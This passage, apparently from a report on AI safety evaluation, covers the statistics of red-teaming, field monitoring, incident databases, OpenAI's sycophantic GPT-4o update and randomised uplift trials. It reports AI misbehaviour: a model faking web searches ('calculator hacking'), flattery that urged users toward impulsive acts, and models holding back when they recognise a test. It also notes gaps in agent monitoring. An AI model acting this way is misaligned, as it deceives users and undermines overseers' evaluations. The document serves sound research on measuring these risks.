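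| Test with no failures | q1 | q0 | Trials | Evidence | Chance the model is unsafe (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits | 12% |

The benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match the single campaign. The five campaigns together provide less evidence than the one because they break acceptable models nearly as often as unsafe ones. They are just as good as the single campaign at breaking unsafe models, so a high attack success rate is not enough to make a clean result convincing.

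The campaign probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real red team. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the testers base each attempt on the previous ones. Counting each attempt as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence.

To estimate q1, researchers run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability, and record how often they succeed. The paper notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report this rate. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model that really is acceptable. Without some estimate of both, readers cannot tell how much evidence a clean result provides. The fixed attack in Nasr and colleagues' competition is an extreme case. It broke none of the systems that people could break, so its q1 for those systems was zero and its clean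 results provided no evidence of safety.

A positive control can mislead if the model under test recognises the exercise and holds back but the control does not. If the true q1 (the chance that a campaign flags an unsafe model) were 50% instead of 90%, one clean campaign would provide only 0.85 bits of evidence that the model is safe, and the chance that it is unsafe would fall from 50% to 36% rather than to 10%.

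The formula also assumes that campaigns are independent. Five clean campaigns with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 would provide 15.85 bits, since all five would miss an unsafe model only once in 100,000 times. But a campaign might miss exactly those unsafe models that fail only in a language none of its testers speak. Further campaigns with similar testers would miss the same models, and the chance of five clean results from an unsafe model would stay at 10%. Recruiting different testers, or changing what they look for, would then help more than repeating the campaign.

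## Field monitoring

Red-teamers can estimate how often attacks on a system succeed, but not how often real users attack it or what goes wrong when nobody is attacking. To find that out, people grade samples of usage logs, collect reports from users and staff, or search public databases of AI incidents. In all of these, the prompts come from real users, so nobody has to guess them. But a harmful event has to get through several steps before anyone counts it, and at each step real cases can be missed and false ones added.

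### Usage logs

In their ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues first determined eligibility. Besides business accounts, temporary chats and the other groups mentioned earlier, they excluded OpenAI's employees, its coding agent Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

Leaving users out of the logs biases the measured violation rate if their rate differs from everyone else's. Suppose the logs cover 70% of replies, with 10 violations per 100,000, and the other 30% have 50 per 100,000. The true overall rate is 22 per 100,000, more than double the logged rate. If the excluded replies had only 2 violations per 100,000, the true rate would be 7.6, lower than the logged rate. Either error is possible for ChatGPT, because people with something to hide may prefer temporary chats, while business users probably have less reason to ask for forbidden content.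 Grading more of the same logs would not show which effect is larger.

Coverage can also be incomplete inside a company. In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its internal AI agents' activity.

An AI grader then checks each sampled reply against a list of known violations. Its misses and false alarms distort the rate as described earlier, and any behaviour missing from the list gets a rate of zero. For example, GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Once OpenAI had a grader for this, it found about 35 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. Williams and colleagues also use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They report that it would have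 caught calculator hacking before release, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The graders label one reply at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over a long conversation in which no single reply breaks a rule. They often need to read the model's reasoning to recognise deception. If newer models reason less openly, graders will miss more deception, and the measured rate may fall while the true rate stays the same. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

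Using one language model to grade another is also somewhat circular, as Tempest-Walters (2025) acknowledges in *Toward AI epidemiology*. In a small trial of the paper's method, the AI judge reproduced its scores on a second run, but it would have repeated any systematic errors too.

Even a perfect grader can assess only what is in the conversation. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the log contains the advice but usually not whether the user followed it. Some victims never use the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, a harm that nobody could have found by grading chatbot replies.

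### Reports from users and staff

Logs record conversations automatically, but a report depends on someone deciding to make it. A user has to notice that something is wrong, blame the system for it and think a report is worth the trouble. Staff may also have something to lose by reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation accident records, cites interviews with pilots in Greece who held back incident reports because they feared blame, stigma and damage to their careers.

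Drug safety researchers have measured how many cases this kind of system misses. Health workers report suspected adverse drug reactions to a local or national scheme. To find out how many go unreported, researchers monitor patients intensively, record the reactions they find, and check which ones reached the scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported (interquartile range 82% to 98%).

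Researchers could easily correct for under-reporting if its rate were constant, but the right multiplier depends on the rate. They would need to multiply the number of reports by about 6 if 82% of reactions went unreported, about 17 if 94% did, and 50 if 98% did. If two drugs caused equally many reactions, but doctors reported 18% of the reactions to one and 2% of the reactions to the other, the first drug would have nine times as many reports.

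Serious drug reactions often go unreported too, although reporting rates vary widely. In five general-practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, it was still 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. On the emergency ward studied in *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, 2 of 146 reactions of all kinds had been reported.

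Some of this variation comes from the people who report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. If an AI company makes its report button easier to find, complaints could rise even though the model hasn't changed.

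AI developers could measure how much their users under-report in the same way, by having people grade a random sample of conversations and counting how many of the bad ones users had reported. Without such a check, fewer complaints could mean either that the model has improved or that users have stopped reporting problems.

Reports can also overcount incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that several users may report the same incident to an online platform. It also says that companies' own disclosures can be biased, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations and so can look worse than a careless competitor.

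### Public incident databases

People outside AI companies can rarely see logs or internal reports, so they often rely on public databases. Volunteers submit cases to the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports into incidents. For a harm to appear in either, someone has to connect it with an AI system and make it public, a journalist has to write about it, and the story has to be added to the database. If half of the remaining cases passed each of those four steps, about 6% would reach the database, the same share as in Hazell and Shakir's median study.

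The share of incidents that go unrecorded is unknown but probably large. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from English-language reports. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three databases and found that AI companies had reported fewer than 2% of the 9,001 incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn from their own incidents.

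The missing cases also differ from the recorded ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, explains that this method favours sudden, alarming events with a legal side. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that a journalist could report.

In principle, the overlap between two databases can show how much they miss. If each database finds cases independently of the other, then:

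total number of cases ≈ (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both

Suppose database A has 100 cases, database B has 80, and 40 are in both. A has half of B's cases, so if the two collect cases independently, A presumably has half of all cases, and the estimated total is 200. Databases that draw on the same newspapers share more cases than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low, and both omit harms that no journalist hears about.

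Some recorded cases may not be AI incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists three whose status depends on the definition. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable. Dates can also be wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues had to use the database's listed date for 865 of the 1,901 incidents they studied most closely, because the records did not say when the harm began.

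### Why rising counts can mislead

The number of recorded incidents is roughly a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

If use triples, harm per use halves and the chance that a harm is recorded doubles, the number of recorded harms triples even though each use is safer. Publicity affects the chance of recording. News coverage per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*. For AI, growing public interest probably brings in more reports, but individual failures may also get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the loss of coverage is probably the larger effect.

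In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors for US conversations in which a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicide or self-harm.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
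| Estimated conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Entries in the OECD monitor rose almost tenfold, while the estimated share of conversations with a bad reply fell by almost half. Most of the 77 entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots. Of the 12 entries in the AI Incident Database, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were general stories. The databases therefore contained far too few cases, and some of their entries were not cases.

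The estimates in the lower half of the table are rough. Mengesha and colleagues based them on OpenAI's figures and assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. OpenAI's shares of good and bad replies also came from what it called "challenging" conversations. Bad replies are probably more common in these than usual, so 4 million may be much too high. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10% chance that both were rising. The remaining 32% covered trends too weak to classify.

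### Changing systems and missing comparison groups

Usage logs avoid the problem of publicity, but trends in them can still mislead because the system and its users keep changing. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, violation rates varied more while one model was in use than they changed from that model to the next. OpenAI had been updating the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and making other adjustments during those periods, so the researchers could not tell how much of the variation came from users. A company that compares the month before a release with the month after could easily credit the new model with a change that has another cause.

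The largest differences between models exceeded the largest variation within one model's period, so logs are more reliable for detecting big changes than small ones.

Monitoring also usually lacks a comparison group. Mengesha and colleagues quote an OpenAI estimate from October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 1.3 million people out of 850 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had two months later. The figure does not show whether ChatGPT made any of them more or less likely to harm themselves, because people who already feel suicidal may turn to a chatbot for support. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who did not use a chatbot.

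Companies can create a comparison group with an A/B test, which gives some users a new version of a product while others keep the old one. The result still depends on what the company measures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this can raise safety concerns, including about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

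The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI ran its usual tests on the update before release. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. In the A/B test, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it, based on measures such as ratings, side-by-side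 preferences and patterns of use.

Expert testers, who were experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new model, were less enthusiastic. Some said this one "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on these impressions, despite positive results from evaluations and an A/B test. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

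The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An average of that week's logs would therefore combine data from the old model, the new model, and the new model with a different system prompt.

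The A/B test had real users and a comparison group, but it still wrongly favoured the update. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and this bias was systematic, so a larger test would probably have favoured the update with even more confidence. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy being told to quit their job and regret it six months later, but a rating given today can't capture that regret.

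Monitoring showed within two days of the full release that the model was sycophantic, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives what share of its replies were affected.

This case does not show that expert testers are generally more reliable than A/B tests. OpenAI wrote about the testers' misgivings because they turned out to be justified, and a company has little reason to publish vague worries about a model that turned out to be fine. OpenAI still changed its procedure, promising to add sycophancy tests and to block releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

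### Common failures, rare catastrophes and unreleased models

Real use is the natural reference for measuring how often a behavior occurs because researchers don't have to extrapolate from artificial prompts. But most monitoring lacks the full coverage of users and the careful human grading that a good reference standard needs.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of 1 million would miss it about 90% of the time, and researchers would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the grader wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 acceptable conversations, the flags in that larger sample would include about three real failures and 300 false alarms. Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about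 50 times a week.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. This makes rare failures easier to find if researchers can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

For the worst outcomes, such as a biological attack, waiting for a case to appear defeats the purpose of safety testing. A short record without attacks is also weak evidence of safety. If attacks occurred at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years. And the rate could change as models become more capable or as more people learn to misuse them.

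An unreleased model has no real-world use to observe, so the closest substitute is logs from its predecessor. OpenAI replays conversations from these logs to make forecasts that it can later check against real traffic. But people may ask a more capable model for different things. Williams and colleagues warn that if a new model can take actions its predecessor could not, old conversations may not reveal failures involving those actions.

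## Randomised trials of people using AI

Field monitoring can show what people do with an AI system, but usually not what they would have done without it. Human uplift trials provide that comparison. Whether they deserve the high rank that randomised trials have in medicine depends on how much bias remains after random assignment.

### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

Random assignment deals with selection bias only in the comparison between the groups as assigned. Bias can still arise before assignment, when people decide whether to volunteer, or after it, when some drop out or break the trial's rules.

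*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, lists several such problems, including control participants who use AI without permission. Suppose AI raises the success rate on a task from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits fully. The control group's success rate rises to 25%, so the trial measures a gain of 15 percentage points instead of 20:

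measured gain = (1 − share of controls using AI) × true gain

Other problems can push the result either way.

| Problem | Likely effect on the measured gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Control participants use AI | Too low |
| Participants have little practice with AI | Too low for skilled users |
| Almost everyone fails the task, or almost everyone succeeds | Too low |
| Better models appear before publication | Too low for current models |
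| Participants know their group and expect AI to help | Probably too high |
| The task is easier than the real one | Often too high |
| Volunteers differ from the people of interest | Either |
| More people drop out of one group | Either |

Flawed medical trials tend to make treatments look better than they are. Several of the problems above instead make AI look less helpful than it is, which is the more dangerous error when a trial tests whether AI could help someone build a weapon.

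Blinding participants is nearly impossible, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised study in which people working with AI agents reproduced published research faster. The study had only five participants, all co-authors of the paper. They may have worked harder in the condition they expected to be faster, and random assignment cannot prevent that.

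### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. The research non-profit Active Site ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks used low-risk materials to represent skills involved in making a virus.

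An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

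That outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The P value of 0.759 comes from a one-sided test of whether the AI group did better, so it is high partly because that group did slightly worse.

Most of the individual tasks went the other way, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* shows.

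| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who gets far in a task counts as a success at every step along the way. Under a statistical model that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

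After seeing the results, the team also fitted a model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit is also plausible.

Dropout and cheating probably biased the results only slightly. Thirteen people in the AI group and twelve in the internet group stopped early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. Leaving them out makes the cell culture result significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). But people may stay or leave partly because of how useful they find the AI, so an analysis of only those who stayed loses some of the protection of randomisation. Four control participants admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used it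 without admitting it.

### Benchmarks and forecasts before the trial

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR. Active Site planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 16% and 8%. The 17 virologists were furthest off with 40% and 30%, although the samples were too small to establish that virologists are worse forecasters.

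The forecast for the AI group was clearly too high. If the true success rate had been 27%, a group of 77 would have had four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups is −9 to +6 percentage points, which also excludes the 15-point gain the medians implied.

The forecasters badly underestimated how hard the work would be for novices, but they may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success. Their median forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's interval for that ratio extends up to 2.62.

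### Inflated benchmarks or an insensitive trial

One explanation for the gap between the benchmark and the trial is that the trial was too small, or its tasks too hard, to detect a real effect. With 75 people in each group, it had a 90% chance of detecting the difference that Active Site had assumed. But Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result.

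An earlier pilot with ten volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had the opposite problem. People without AI mostly completed the task, which left little room for AI to help. The paper recommends measuring success at many points instead of relying on a single test of whether uplift occurred. Active Site's 22 steps support this recommendation because they revealed a pattern that the main outcome missed.

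The other explanation is that benchmarks overstated what novices could get from the models. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some errors came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. That was the only task in which the AI group had a lower success rate than the control group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from text.

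Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This comparison is not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit.

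The two explanations are compatible. The trial is good evidence against a gain of 15 percentage points in completing all the core tasks, but poor evidence against a smaller gain. The benchmark may have measured well how o3 answers virology questions, but it was a mistake to treat its score as an estimate of how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory.

The results changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again, the median probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030.

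### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

A second study helps separate the difficulty of laboratory work from the difficulty of using AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. They report that AI made the novices 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times.

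Novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it on the virology test where AI had beaten 94% of experts. Experts without AI scored 22%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may be unfair.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. The test required no laboratory skill, so much of a model's ability can be lost just because a person has to ask the questions and choose the answer. But on another difficult exam, the assisted novices beat the best model, 28% to 21%.

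The study is weaker than Active Site's in some respects. Only 47 of the 57 participants were randomly assigned. The other ten, who did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternated between AI and no AI in a fixed order. These ten were mostly staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a very hard question when they had no AI. A few participants found some of the questions online.

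The size of the gain also depended on what the control group had. In one long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the two groups' scores were statistically similar, at 53% with AI and 58% without. On other tasks, AI may have helped partly by finding the kind of information that the paper supplied here. This result is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

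Safeguards do not explain why AI helped less in Active Site's laboratory, because the models used there had no safety classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, nearly 90% of AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures of success.

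### Software developers who did not want to work without AI

Trials of ordinary work face fewer ethical limits, because participants can do the real task. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

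METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. By then, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One explained, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

Randomisation cannot correct for jobs that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten equally long jobs, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. The average saving is 25%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if the researchers randomise the other seven correctly.

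Other problems arose after tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest of these tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% interval |
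|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the follow-up probably understates the time saved and is only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep developers who disliked working without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speedups of 5% to 25% for different kinds of developers and jobs. Its combined estimate is 20%, compared with about 6% in the raw data, but the author chose values that favoured a large speedup to see how much selection could matter.

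This problem gets worse as AI improves, because people who find AI more useful are less willing to join a control group, and those who refuse are often the ones who would gain the most from it. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments and fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding jobs back from the study, but would be less like their normal work.

### How many trials there are and how they differ

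Nobody has a complete count of these trials, partly because some remain secret. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six concerned biology, and the rest covered subjects such as software, cybersecurity and medicine. Three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the public record may be as selective as it is for red-teaming.

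For weapons-related studies, there is a list in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list covers ten earlier studies, including some by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds a new one by Amazon with 527 participants. Not all of them had a control group. These are the main ones that did:

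| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant effect (P = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Planning and finding information | At most a mild effect, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Written plans | 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |
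| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | No significant effect on the main outcome |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written plans | Material effect for radiological weapons only |

The results cannot simply be averaged, because writing a better plan and completing a laboratory task are different outcomes. The models also date from 2023 to 2026.

Amazon's study shows how much the result depends on which outcome is measured and on the decision rule. People with a little relevant education wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. The experts judged the model's instruction to be expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases they rated, but the model did not meet the study's standard for material uplift in chemistry. An expert-level explanation adds little if the same information is easy to find elsewhere or if the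 user cannot apply it.

That standard was also strict. An improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one, so a model that helped a great deal with only one of these tasks would not have met it. Nobody could ethically carry out the plans, so the experts' ratings may not match what would happen in reality.

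Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited people who were easy to reach. Active Site's volunteers were mainly students near Boston, who may have been less determined than a real attacker and certainly had less time than someone who could work for months. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but they had recruited only people with very little experience.

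*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version so that everyone gets the same treatment. Active Site instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out, the latter only four days before the trial ended. Adding them made the tools more realistic and the results slower to become outdated, but it also made the treatment harder to define. The trial provides no direct evidence about newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

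The guidelines also recommend a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also make a trial of any given size more likely to miss a real danger. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines makes trials more accurate.

Randomised trials still have the strongest case for a high rank on questions about the effects of using AI, because logs usually have no comparison group and METR found developers' own estimates of their speedup unreliable. But that case rests on the logic of random assignment rather than on measurements of bias. Medical researchers could measure how much each flaw distorted results by comparing many trials of the same treatment, whereas AI researchers have at most a few dozen trials, which cover very different tasks.

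Time is a bigger obstacle to running more of these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. But it took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four leading models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work. The co-author writing for METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. This would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once people have downloaded the model.

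## What happens when the same system is tested in several ways

The laboratory trial and the virology benchmark in the previous section measured different things, so the gap between their results cannot show how biased either one was. Two other projects come closer to the paired studies that a ranking requires. NIST ran three kinds of test on the same AI applications. OpenAI forecast how often its new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with how the models behaved in real use.

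### Three kinds of test on the same applications

In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with a fixed list of prompts (which it calls model testing), red-teaming and field testing.

The applications were chatbots whose harmless tasks stood in for riskier ones, as Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*. A chatbot that must discuss a television series without giving away later episodes stands in for one that must withhold information about dangerous biological materials. A meal planner tests whether a model serves some groups of people worse than others, and a travel planner tests whether it confidently states falsehoods.

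Red-teamers tried to make each chatbot break its rules by giving forbidden information or withholding permitted information. Field testers imagined that they wanted to plan a meal or a trip, or read about a series, and chatted until they had what they needed. Both groups then filled in questionnaires, and trained annotators rated the conversations from all three kinds of test. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work as intended.

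In the report's appendix, NIST (2025) gives the scores of three applications as examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application scored its highest risk on a different test. An evaluator who ran only the fixed prompts would have found almost no fault with the travel planner, and one who ran only the field test would have missed most of the meal planner's apparent problems. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task.

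The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. This rule is cautious, but it turns random error into an upward bias. Suppose the true risk is 3 on every test and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores will then average about 3.85. The rule also gives the noisiest test the most influence, and there were only three fixed prompts for the television chatbot, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner.

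### Why the pilot's tests disagreed

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the chatbot may respond badly to single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble what people ask a meal planner. All eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, and one was a request for them "the more raw, the better".

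Users' leniency can explain only part of the gap. Annotators also scored the field testers' conversations with the meal planner. Their score was 3.56, higher than the users' own 2.03 but far below the 6.30 for the scripted prompts.

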